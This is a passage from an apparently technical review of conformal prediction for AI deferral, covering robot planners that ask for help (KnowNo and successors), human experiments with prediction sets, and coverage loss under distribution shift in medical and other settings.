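Every answer in the multiple-choice format is a single letter, which avoids the problem of comparing wordings of different lengths. When Ren and colleagues used the probability of the whole sentence instead, the results were worse. For instructions with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time instead of 79% of the time, and the average set grew from 2.17 options to 4.06.

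If the person always picks the right option when the set contains it, 85% coverage guarantees that the robot and the person together choose correctly in at least 85% of tasks. When a set of several options lacks the right one, the person stops the robot, so the robot acts wrongly only when the set contains a single, wrong option. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios and applied the Beta correction described earlier, allowing a 1% chance that coverage falls below the target. For an 85% target, the correction lowers α from 0.15 to about 0.11, so the robot asks for help somewhat more often.

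### One threshold for a whole task

Sorting three objects takes three decisions. If each set had 95% coverage and the misses were independent, every set would contain the right step in about 86% of three-step tasks and 60% of ten-step tasks. The steps of a task are also not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one case and score it by the lowest probability the model gives to any of its right steps. In an invented example, the model gives the right steps of a three-step task probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80, so the task's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The usual calculation on a calibration set of whole tasks then gives one probability cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.30, all three right steps are in their prediction sets, because even the lowest probability, 0.35, is above it. The robot can apply this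 cutoff at each step without knowing what comes later.

The calibration tasks contain only situations that follow from correct steps. A robot in use meets the same kind of situation until its first miss, at which point the task has failed. However, tasks with one hard step lower the cutoff for every step, so the robot also asks more questions on easy steps.

Some instructions have several right answers, such as "bring me a soda" when either a Coke or a Sprite will do. In these cases, calibration uses the acceptable option with the highest probability, and the prediction set only has to contain that one.

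### The physical trials

In the first experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates for a simulated person who liked healthy food. The language model, PaLM 2-L, received only some of this person's preferences and had to infer the rest. Each of the 50 trials had three items, and the target was 75%.

In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them in drawers or threw them away. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some could have led to unsafe actions. The target was 85%.

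| Trial and method | Right plan | Task completed | Average set size | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, uncalibrated sets | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | – | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Kitchen, uncalibrated sets | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
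| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | – | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 87% | not tested | 2.50 | 86% |

Help roughly doubled the success rate in the sorting task, but the robot finished only four of the 50 trials without asking for it. Fifty trials are also too few to test the guarantee closely, since a measured rate of 74% is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 85%.

In the kitchen, the robot acted alone in 33% of cases, although its top option would have been right in 62%. So in at least 29% of cases it asked for help when its top option was right, which counts as a false abstention. Some of these requests were still reasonable, because the top option for an ambiguous instruction can be right by luck.

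GPT-3.5 was a poor planner because it was biased toward the letters D and E regardless of the options. KnowNo still met the planning target by asking for help more often, as the theory predicts. But the robot would have acted alone in only 14% of cases, and 13% of the prediction sets missed the right option. If nearly all of those sets contained only one option, nearly all of the robot's independent actions would have been wrong. The published rates can't rule this out, and a user who saw only the 87% coverage rate would not notice.

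### The comparison with uncalibrated sets

Each uncalibrated set in the table contains the most probable options, added in order until their probabilities total a stated level. At a level of 75%, the sorting robot would have asked for help at 87% of steps. To match KnowNo's planning success, Ren and colleagues had to lower the level to 58% in sorting and 76% in the kitchen. The robot still asked 14 percentage points more often than with KnowNo in both trials (measured per step in the sorting task).

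Finding the 58% took trial runs with known answers, which is also a kind of calibration, so the matched comparison is between two ways of building a set. KnowNo uses a single cutoff, as least ambiguous sets do, while the other method adds up probabilities, as APS does. The 14 points are therefore evidence for the single cutoff. Calibration separately lets a user name a target in advance and expect to meet it.

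Ren and colleagues also tried asking the language model directly whether it was certain. This worked well at some success rates, but the user could not choose the rate.

### Questions that miss the ambiguity

KnowNo can produce a singleton set even when the instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen scenario, the person said, "Put the soda in the drawer." There were two sodas and two drawers, but KnowNo's set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The person happened to want that, so the case counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the singleton to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have done the wrong thing without asking.

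In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) argue that such problems don't show up in the success rate and the help rate. They add an *overstep rate*, another name for the acted-on error rate, and an *overask rate*, the share of clear instructions on which the robot asks anyway. They also count sets with irrelevant options. If someone wants a soda and the set is {Coke, Sprite, apple}, the set covers the right answer, but the robot's question needlessly includes the apple.

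Liang and colleagues address this by improving the probabilities before calibration. The planner looks up three similar instructions in a store of 400 worked examples, each with an explanation of which options were acceptable, and uses them to reason about the new instruction. The team reports that this planner asks fewer unnecessary questions than KnowNo at the same statistical guarantee.

### Plans that the robot cannot carry out

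KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of a step and assumes that the robot can perform it. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, below the user's target of 85%. An older planner, SayCan, accounts for the robot's ability by combining the language model's score with a learned estimate of whether the robot can succeed at the step, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

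Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, bring the robot's abilities into the prediction set. Their robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned simulator predicts how each would turn out. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and gives each distinct description a probability, along with "none of the above". The set then leads to one of three responses:

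- If it contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person meant.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over the controls.

A spoken answer takes much less effort than steering a robot arm. When the robot placed a cup in one of two bins, people intervened in 6% of steps, counting each question as one step. The figure was 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot asked whenever several copies of its control network disagreed. For inserting a block into a hole, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order.

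With ambiguous instructions, the calibrated system succeeded 15 percentage points more often than an uncalibrated version, a difference of only three trials out of 20. The guarantee also depends on a new assumption, that the written descriptions match what the movements would do.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on the outcomes of whole tasks instead. Their robots use a single network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, so there is no list of options and no prediction set. A second network estimates how much each movement differs from what an expert would do, and the robot asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold.

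Liu and colleagues choose the threshold by running every calibration task with every candidate threshold and counting the failures. Like Dong and Shinnou, they keep only thresholds that meet the limit with high confidence, but they also correct for testing many thresholds. From these, they pick the one with the fewest requests for help. Failures caused by a bad decision, a slipping gripper or bad advice all count, so neither the robot nor the helper has to be perfect, but the helper must perform as well in use as during calibration.

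In simulation, the robots met their success target in 11 of 12 combinations of network and task group; in the other, they reached 78.9% against a target of 80%. They asked for a lot of help. With one network, π0-FAST, the average success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, but the expert made 49% of the decisions. Asking just as often but at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. On the longest tasks, the expert made 66% of the decisions and the robot still failed more than half the time, though it met the 40% success target. The expert was another trained network, so these results don't measure how well a person would have done.

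A better robot may need less help. In *VLAConf* (2026), a stronger network completed 88.7% of 300 simulated runs by itself, and 94.7% when an expert took over briefly, once per run, in 10% of them. But the researchers picked those 10% by ranking the test runs afterward, which a robot in use cannot do.

### Training the planner to ask less

All these methods calibrate the planner after training and don't change the training itself. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) instead trains a language model to produce small sets. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective, which rewards a high probability for the right action. The penalty applies when the set contains the right action and at least one other, and it grows as the probability of the most likely other action rises further above the cutoff. Because training changes the probabilities, the software recomputes the cutoff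 at regular intervals.

The penalty for large sets is close to zero when the right action is missing from the set, so the model learns to include the right action before it learns to make the set smaller. An older method that penalised large sets in all cases failed completely here, because the model began with confident wrong answers and the training signal was too weak to change them.

One trial tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, in a grid world where an agent moves and picks up coloured objects, choosing among six actions at each step. With a 95% target, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty cut that by about a quarter, to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any question from 41.2% to 49.8%.

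| Target coverage | Help rate, ordinary training | Help rate, CoFineLLM | Actual coverage, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 97.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% | 97.6% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% | 98.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% | 99.0% |

The last column shows that the sets were much more conservative than the user had requested. At the 85% target, the planner was right on 97% of missions and asked for help at only 1% of steps. A user who wanted 95% would have done better to request 85% here, though this isn't guaranteed to work elsewhere. The sets may have been too conservative because a mission can have several correct plans, while calibration scores only one.

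### Longer routes through buildings

*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, September 2026) applies whole-task calibration to simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. At each point, the agent chooses a neighbouring viewpoint or stops. Routes vary in length and in the number of choices they involve.

Feliren and colleagues first treated every step as a separate case. For a navigation model called DUET and a 90% target, the sets contained the right action at only 85.4% of steps. Their new method divides each step's score by 2 minus the model's top probability, then gives each route the score of its worst step. The division loosens the threshold where the model is unsure. Coverage rose to 96.5% of steps, but the average set grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7.

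The guarantee is stricter than it looks from that figure, because the right action must be in the set at every step of a route. When Feliren and colleagues drew calibration and test routes from the same pool, the share of fully covered routes was almost exactly on target. When the test routes came from new buildings, the share fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset, even though coverage per step stayed above target.

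With sets this large, the singleton rule leads to constant questions, so they also let the agent act on larger sets. A simulated helper who was always right gave these results for DUET:

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions in the set | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action in the set | 68.7% | 98.8% |

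When the agent acts on a larger set, it takes the model's top choice. Compared with the third rule, the last rule more than doubles the number of questions and raises the success rate by 7.7 percentage points. Feliren and colleagues tried these size limits on the test routes, so a user would have to choose a limit using other data. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the assisted routes, because the helper's actions change what the agent sees afterwards.

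### When the planner needs a single formula

Some robots plan from a formula in *temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the door within ten seconds and never enter the kitchen". A language model can translate an instruction into such a formula, but a robot that correctly follows a wrong translation will do the wrong task. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula piece by piece. When the first model's output for a piece is too uncertain, the system uses a second model, and it asks the user only if the uncertainty remains.

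Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, point out that a planner executes a single formula, so it cannot use a set of candidates. Their system either accepts the translation or abstains, and it limits the joint error rate with the same conformal risk control that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used for chatbots. The confidence score combines two checks. In the first, one model turns the formula back into ordinary language and another compares the result with the original instruction. In the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how many of the formulas are equivalent.

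The second check alone gives only a few distinct values, like the match count for chatbots. With that check alone, the system could not certify any joint error rate below 27% on formulas with time limits, so it abstained on everything at α = 0.10. With both checks, it accepted 34.7% of the translations.

GPT-5.2, given 20 examples, got 48% of these translations wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested three levels of difficulty at six values of α, and the joint error rate was below α or within one standard error of it in all 18 settings. With an ordinary conformal threshold on the same score, the joint error rate exceeded α by more than one standard error in 13 of the 18. The ordinary threshold is built for coverage, so it accepts more formulas when α is smaller. On the simplest instructions, its joint error rate was 34.9% at α = 0.05 and 23.7% at α = 0.30.

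Some errors can't be detected by any score of this kind, because 114 instructions in the benchmark appear with conflicting reference formulas. With 34.7% of translations accepted, a joint error rate of 10% means that up to 29% of the formulas that reach the robot could be wrong. Another test used a fine-tuned model that translated into a different logic and made errors about 15% of the time. The system accepted 88.9% of its translations at the same α, so at most about 11% of the formulas that reach the robot could be wrong.

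## Experiments with people who receive the set or the deferred case

Some of the robot trials used a simulated helper who always knew the right answer, but a doctor who receives a deferred photograph can be wrong. The clinic also has to decide whether to show the doctor the prediction set. The set {eczema, psoriasis} may save the doctor from considering unlikely diagnoses, but it may mislead the doctor if the patient has ringworm. Most of the experiments on whether to show people the set used members of the public, recruited online and paid to label pictures or sentences.

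### Sets compared with a fixed list

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people and registered their main analyses in advance. Each participant did one of three tasks: naming an everyday object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds (20 possible answers), choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment (10 possible answers), or deciding what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to (10 possible answers).

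For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers chose α so that the conformal sets contained the right answer about as often as the three-answer lists did, and told participants how often this was. The table gives the differences in accuracy as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread among participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

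| Comparison | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers, against no help | 0.3 (not significant) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Conformal set, against no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Conformal set, against three answers | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

In the emotion task, the 0.4 in the last row corresponds to 59.1% accuracy with conformal sets and 55.4% with the fixed lists. Coverage was about equal, so the conformal sets' advantage must come from their smaller average size (1.7 to 2.5 answers, depending on the task), from the information their size gives people about the model's uncertainty, or from both.

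But the model alone was right on 67.2% of the comments, and it also did better than the assisted participants on names. On objects, even people without help did better than the model. So on two of the three tasks, always accepting the model's top answer would have been more accurate than asking a person who could see the set.

Conformal sets had their largest advantage over the other two conditions when they contained a single answer. A system that follows the singleton rule never sends those cases to a person, so the benefit on deferred cases is probably smaller than the table suggests. People without help were also less accurate on the cases with larger sets. A doctor who is right on 90% of all photographs may therefore be right on far fewer of the deferred ones. (The researchers had not planned these two comparisons in advance.)

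In a follow-up, another 50 people did the emotion task with a less efficient conformal method, which raised the average set size from 2.49 to 2.77. Accuracy fell to 56.9%. For sets of a given size, people did about equally well with both methods, but the less efficient one produced fewer sets with only one label.

The sets didn't reliably save time. People with conformal sets were clearly faster than people without help on the names task (d = 0.9), but their speed didn't differ significantly on the other two tasks. Showing the sets to a doctor in a clinic may therefore not shorten the doctor's queue.

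Participants chose an answer from the conformal set 92% to 99% of the time, almost exactly as often as the sets contained the right answer. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that variation in set size helps people judge when to trust a set. The similarity between the two rates is weak evidence for this, because someone who rejected 6% of the sets at random would also match 94% coverage.

### Unfamiliar photographs and very large sets

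Hullman also helped run a larger test of sets on difficult images. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to each label 16 photographs from ImageNet. One group of 150 saw no predictions, and three other groups of 150 saw, respectively, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, and a RAPS set at α = 0.05. The top-one and top-ten groups also saw the model's probabilities. Everyone could search the full list of 1,000 categories and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct label.

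Each person saw four ordinary photographs and twelve that the researchers had made unlike the model's training images by adding heavy blur, snow or frost. Across all the photographs, people's accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the model's top answer, 64% with its top ten and 66% with the prediction sets.

The sets did worst on easy unfamiliar photographs, where people got 79.5% right with a set, 85.7% with the top ten answers and 89.6% with just the top one. On hard unfamiliar photographs, where the model gave the right label a low probability, the results depended on set size:

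| Average set size | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled people's accuracy compared with no help, but sets of about 91 labels made no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be better to withhold the predictions in such cases. They could not explain why unaided people did much better on the photographs with the larger sets than on those with the smaller ones.

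Sets can be even larger without any blur or snow. In a test on 25,000 ordinary photographs, the researchers counted 1,179 with more than 100 labels. (Their count has no entry for sets of 61 to 100 labels, so some of the 1,179 may have been in that range.)

The experiment was fairly favorable to the sets. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee coverage on altered photographs, but the sets for the hard ones happened to contain the right label 90% of the time. People still found it in only about half of the cases. With lower coverage, large sets might have done more harm than good.

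Participants also showed signs of relying too much on the model. Its top answer was wrong for at least nine in ten of the hard unfamiliar photographs, and people who saw it did worse than people who saw no prediction. For the unfamiliar photographs, 48% of people shown conformal sets always chose an answer from the set, compared with 25% of people shown the top ten answers and 3% of people shown only the top answer.

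At the end, participants said how much they would pay for the same kind of help in another round. The average for conformal sets was $1.78, although the sets had raised expected earnings by only about $0.98. People overvalued the other two displays by similar amounts.

### Deferring some cases before building the sets

Removing the hardest cases first can avoid showing people very large sets. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) train a model with an extra output that means "defer to the person", which it learns to use when the person is likely to be right. They then drop the calibration cases that the model would defer and compute the conformal threshold from the rest. As with the selection rules described earlier, the coverage guarantee holds among the cases that the model keeps.

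Removing hard cases lowers the threshold for the remaining cases. Suppose the skin clinic has 999 calibration photographs and α = 0.10, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score and 99 photographs score higher. The clinic then defers 200 photographs, including 80 of those 99. Of the remaining 799, only 19 score above the old threshold, but at α = 0.10, 79 can score above the new one. The threshold can therefore drop to the 720th smallest of the remaining scores, and each set includes fewer diagnoses.

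On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, deferring 20% of cases cut the average RAPS set from 3.75 labels to 2.36. The model's accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 65% to 73%. When a simulated expert with 70% accuracy handled the deferred cases, the combined accuracy was 72%.

Babbar and colleagues also offer a proof that the sets will contain fewer wrong labels whenever the model does better on average on the remaining cases, but it wrongly assumes that a better average score always implies a better threshold. Suppose the model does extremely badly on 40 of the clinic's 999 photographs, α is 0.05, and the clinic defers 250 moderately hard photographs but keeps those 40. The remaining cases are easier on average, but the 40 now make up 5.3% of them, more than the permitted 5%. The threshold jumps to the score of one of the 40 and the sets get larger, so the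 deferral rule has to catch the cases with the very worst scores.

The paper reports 120 participants, although the groups it describes add up to 110. In the first experiment, 30 people labelled 18 photographs each. Half saw the model's top answer and half saw a RAPS set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, so the accuracy figures don't support the abstract's claim that sets improve the team's performance. With only 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the sets showed no advantage even though the researchers had picked photographs whose sets all contained the right answer, while the top answer was wrong for a third of them.

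People who received sets rated the model as more useful (6.9 out of 10, against 5.4) and more trustworthy (8.0 against 5.9). The second experiment suggests that greater trust without greater accuracy has drawbacks as well as benefits.

In that experiment, 60 people labelled 15 photographs each. One group saw ordinary RAPS sets for all 15. The other saw smaller sets for 12 and, for the other three, a message that the model's prediction was uncertain and the decision was theirs. Accuracy was 67% in the first group and 76% in the second (d = 0.83). On the 12 photographs for which both groups saw a set, accuracy was 81% in the first group and 88% in the second, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

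The three deferred photographs show how a bad set can mislead people. One was of a forest, and its RAPS set contained "willow tree", "snake", "ray", "crocodile" and "lizard". Participants could still answer "forest", but across all three photographs 93% of answers were wrong labels from the set, so at most 7% were right. The published averages imply that people who saw no set got roughly 28% right.

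Here too the researchers chose the photographs by hand. They picked the three deferred ones because the sets missed the right label, so 20% of the sets missed it, twice the permitted rate. Cresswell and colleagues object that such selection invalidates the coverage guarantee. The selection probably also exaggerates the overall gap of nine points. The experiment is still good evidence that people follow a wrong set even when they are free to ignore it.

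### Restricting the person to the set

If people rarely choose an answer outside the set anyway, a system could forbid it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) require the expert to choose from the set, so the expert doesn't have to judge when to trust the model. A low α produces larger sets, which leave the expert with a hard choice. Raising α shrinks the sets, but they more often omit the right answer, in which case the expert is certain to be wrong.

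With n calibration cases there are only n possible thresholds, so the software can estimate the expert's accuracy at each one and pick the best. It bases the estimate on how often the expert confuses each pair of labels when working alone. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses eczema cases as eczema 60% of the time, psoriasis 20% and ringworm 20%. If the set is {eczema, psoriasis}, the software treats the doctor as still choosing eczema three times as often as psoriasis, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% on these cases.

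In a test on photographs in ten categories, people working alone were right 94.7% of the time and the best of three models 96.4%. Straitouri and colleagues estimated that people would be right 99.0% of the time if they had to choose from the prediction set. They simulated these choices with the same formula they had used to choose α, and nobody used the system itself. The simulations also suggest that more accurate experts need a lower α. The best α for a doctor's shortlist may therefore differ from the best α for deciding which photographs to defer, and a clinic could use two values.

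In a follow-up study, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 noisy photographs into 16 categories. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model was right 84.8% of the time. Participants using the strict version of the system had to choose from the prediction set, while those using the lenient version could also select "Other" and pick any category.

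The strict version gave higher accuracy at every α worth considering, though the researchers plot the gap without giving it as a number. In the lenient version, people chose a wrong answer when the set contained the right one more often than they found the right answer outside a set that lacked it. Some of these errors don't count against the lenient version, because people restricted to the set can also choose a wrong label from it.

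The follow-up also replaced the formula for predicting people's choices with a search that learns from their actual answers. The search relies on the assumption that someone who picks the right label from a set of five would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. One answer then provides information about many values of α, so the search needs far fewer answers. The data support this assumption on average, because people were more accurate with smaller sets except on easy photographs. The α from the search led to higher accuracy than the α from the formula, so a clinic has reason to be wary of tuning a system on simulated doctors alone.

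Restricting people to prediction sets can cause new mistakes even when it raises their average accuracy. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly alone and 850 correctly when restricted to the sets. If the restriction corrects 80 mistakes and causes 30, then 30 patients get a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have avoided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, use conformal risk control to keep the frequency of such cases below a chosen limit. Nobody can observe the same person deciding the same case both with and without the restriction, so the guarantee needs assumptions about how people choose. Using answers from two studies with human participants, they found a trade-off between raising accuracy and avoiding this kind of harm.

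Straitouri and colleagues compare the restriction to the automatic limits on an aircraft's controls and accept that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances. A dermatologist who recognises ringworm when the set is {eczema, psoriasis} would need to switch it off. Each override reduces the control that the restriction was meant to provide.

### Choosing which expert receives the case

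When several people are available, the labels in the set can help decide who gets the case. Suppose one doctor is right on 85% of all photographs but only 70% of those where the choice is between eczema and psoriasis. A colleague is right on 75% of all photographs but 90% of the ones with that choice. If the set is {eczema, psoriasis}, the photograph should go to the colleague.

The multi-expert system tested in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* uses the prediction set to choose which expert receives a deferred case. For each expert, the software takes past cases where both the expert's answer and the right answer belong to the current set, and calculates the share that the expert got right. The case goes to the expert with the highest share, or to the one with the best overall record if the set is empty. Experts can join or leave without retraining, as long as the software has a record of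 their past answers.

The test replayed labels that 2,571 people had already given to photographs in ten categories, so no expert received a case live or saw a set. These are the best results for one of the models, with a separate α for each rule:

| Who handles the deferred cases | Accuracy | Share deferred | Cases per person consulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the model answers everything) | 92.4% | 0% | none |
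| A random expert | 96.9% | 26% | 1.5 |
| The expert with the best overall record | 99.0% | 67% | 36 |
| The expert who best separates the labels in the set | 99.6% | 63% | 4.3 |

Sending every photograph to the best available expert gave an accuracy of 99.0% and an average of 49 cases per person consulted, about 11 times as many as in the last row. The load in the last row was lower mostly because the work was spread among more people. The figures imply that the system consulted about 1,300 people instead of about 180. A clinic with five doctors can't spread the work that widely, and it would still have to review 63% of its photographs. With the other models and scores, the share needing review was as high as 96%.

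The results are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked each α by its accuracy on the test data. The rule also needs many past answers from each person. Its advantage over the best available expert disappeared when the software had about 15 answers per category from each person instead of about 20. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) also extends prediction sets from a single expert to several who share a support system.

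### From online participants to specialists

Several of these papers call their participants "experts", but the tasks, such as recognizing a bottle or a dog, required no special training. Telling a melanoma from a harmless mole takes years of practice. A specialist might reject a bad set more quickly than the people who looked at the forest, but might also dismiss a good one, and these experiments can't show which is more common. They do show how people handle small and large sets when they have little else to go on, whereas a doctor can also examine the patient.

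The conditions also differed from clinical work. In the ImageNet experiment, participants spent about 20 minutes on the task and lost 25 cents for a wrong label. The results can't show how a reviewer performs after several hours, or when a mistake could harm a patient. Cresswell and colleagues showed participants the right answer after each decision, while a doctor may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn the outcome. A doctor in a deferral system also sees mostly hard cases, whereas these participants saw a mixture of easy and hard ones.

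In the experiments with live participants, people answered every case, including those with sets containing a single label. Only the replay of recorded labels used a system in which the model answered the single-label cases alone and deferred the rest to people. The live experiments are therefore better evidence on whether to show people a set than on whether combining automatic answers with deferral improves the final decisions.

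Hullman and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions about the best coverage level or conformal method from any single experiment. A clinic could run its own experiment by hiding the set from the doctor for a random half of the deferred photographs, then checking the diagnoses against biopsy results or a specialist panel. If the doctors are right on about 80% of deferred cases without the set, detecting an improvement to 85% would take roughly 900 photographs in each half. If 40% of photographs are deferred, the clinic would have to receive about 4,500 to get those 1,800.

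## Changed conditions and systems in use

The clinic's photographs can stop resembling its calibration cases when the seasons change or patients buy new phones, and the coverage guarantee then no longer holds. The software's own answers can also change which photographs it receives later. If it wrongly diagnoses eczema and the cream fails, the same rash comes back in a new photograph, so difficult rashes become more common among the photographs. In both situations, the model may be so confident in a wrong answer that the prediction set contains only that answer, and the doctor never sees the case.

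### Losses of coverage when the inputs change

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect cancer in stored prostate biopsies. They set α at 0.001 and flagged a biopsy for a pathologist when its prediction set contained both "benign" and "cancer".

| Test biopsies | Deferral rate | Wrong actions | Acted-on error rate |
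|---|---|---|---|
| 794 from the same laboratory and scanners | 22% | 1 | 0.2% |
| 179 with rare kinds of tissue | 80% | 3 | 8.3% |

On the rare tissue, deferral did much of what it should. The network alone would have made 44 errors instead of 3. But 3 errors in 179 cases is a joint error rate of 1.7%, 17 times the chosen α, and the system handled only 36 of these biopsies by itself. (Even in the home laboratory the 0.1% was probably only nominal, since the calibration set held 837 cases instead of the 999 that this α needs.)

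When the slides came from a different scanner, the miss rate exceeded α at every level. Coverage also failed on slides from two outside laboratories. A standard statistical test could detect the change after 49 biopsies from the new scanner and after 10 and 12 from the two laboratories. Kasa and Taylor (2023), in *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, found that coverage fell substantially across many conformal methods and image networks.

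The same disruption can reduce coverage sharply on one prediction task and barely affect it on another. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) studied eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were trained on data up to February 2020, calibrated on data from the following months, and tested on data from after July 2020. With a 90% target, coverage fell by 77.1 percentage points for predicting payment terms but by only 0.1 points for predicting the sales office.

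Lee ran standard tests for changed data, but they flagged all eight tasks and so couldn't identify which models would fail. A better warning sign was how heavily a model relied on its most important input, which had a rank correlation of 0.83 with lost coverage across the eight tasks. The payment-terms model drew 54% of its feature importance from one input. The sign isn't dependable, because the sales-office model drew 43% from one input and lost almost no coverage. It also worked much less well for random forests and neural networks.

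A small change in conditions can reduce coverage only by a limited amount. Lee cites a result by Barber and colleagues that bounds the loss by the distance between the old and new distributions of scores. If 8% of the clinic's photographs come from a new phone and the rest are as before, coverage falls by at most 8 points. All of the extra misses could still be cases that the system answers automatically and gets wrong.

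### Confident errors

Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on records from a hospital in Vellore, India. The test then moved to 97 patients from a hospital in Boston. The target was 90% coverage. The reported set sizes and coverage imply these results for a system that acts only on singletons:

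| Model | Deferral rate, Vellore | Deferral rate, Boston | Coverage, Boston | Acted-on error rate, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.6% | 0% | 23.7% | 76% |
| Random forest | 3.3% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 74% |
| XGBoost | 3.3% | 52.6% | 22.7% | 52% |
| Support vector machine | 8.2% | 6.2% | 21.6% | 77% |
| Naive Bayes | 0% | 1.0% | 24.7% | 75% |

With logistic regression, the system would have deferred nobody and been wrong about three in four patients. Its coverage equaled the share of Boston patients who had the disease, the same result as labeling every patient ill. With XGBoost, more than half of the sets were empty, so the singleton rule would have caught many of the errors, but the remaining answers were no more accurate than a coin toss.

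The test was deliberately harsh. The share of patients with the disease fell from 62.5% in Vellore to 23.7% in Boston, and seven of the 24 inputs were missing there, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from Vellore. The models could barely rank the Boston patients by risk. A simple check for missing inputs would have stopped the system before it produced a result for any Boston patient.

Monitoring the sets themselves would have been less reliable. In a guide for financial firms, AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, proposes tracking average set size as a warning sign that needs no labels, reasoning that sets expand when the model is uncertain. But in Eniolade's test, the average fell for four of the five models and rose by only 0.02 for the fifth. Checking only for larger sets would have missed the collapse, though also counting empty sets would have revealed XGBoost's.

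*Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that enlarges the sets when the model spreads its probability over many answers. The method needs no new labels, and it worked on image benchmarks except under the most severe changes. But it depends on the model becoming less certain when conditions change. In Lee's worst tasks, the models became more certain as their coverage fell sharply, so the method would have done little to enlarge the sets.

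### New calibration cases and weighted old ones

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate on cases from the new conditions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues did this with 5,000 images from ImageNet-V2, a newer version of the ImageNet benchmark, and restored coverage without retraining the networks. Recalibration requires newly labeled cases, which a clinic may have to wait for.

*Weighted* conformal prediction reuses the old cases but counts some more than others. Suppose 80 of the clinic's 100 calibration photographs date from winter and 20 from summer, but half of the new photographs come from summer. Each photograph's weight is its season's share of the new photographs divided by that season's share of the calibration photographs, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for winter and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for summer. At α = 0.05, the threshold is the lowest score such that photographs with that score or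 lower make up at least 95% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new photograph being classified, which is given an infinite score. This weight replaces the "+1" in the ordinary formula.

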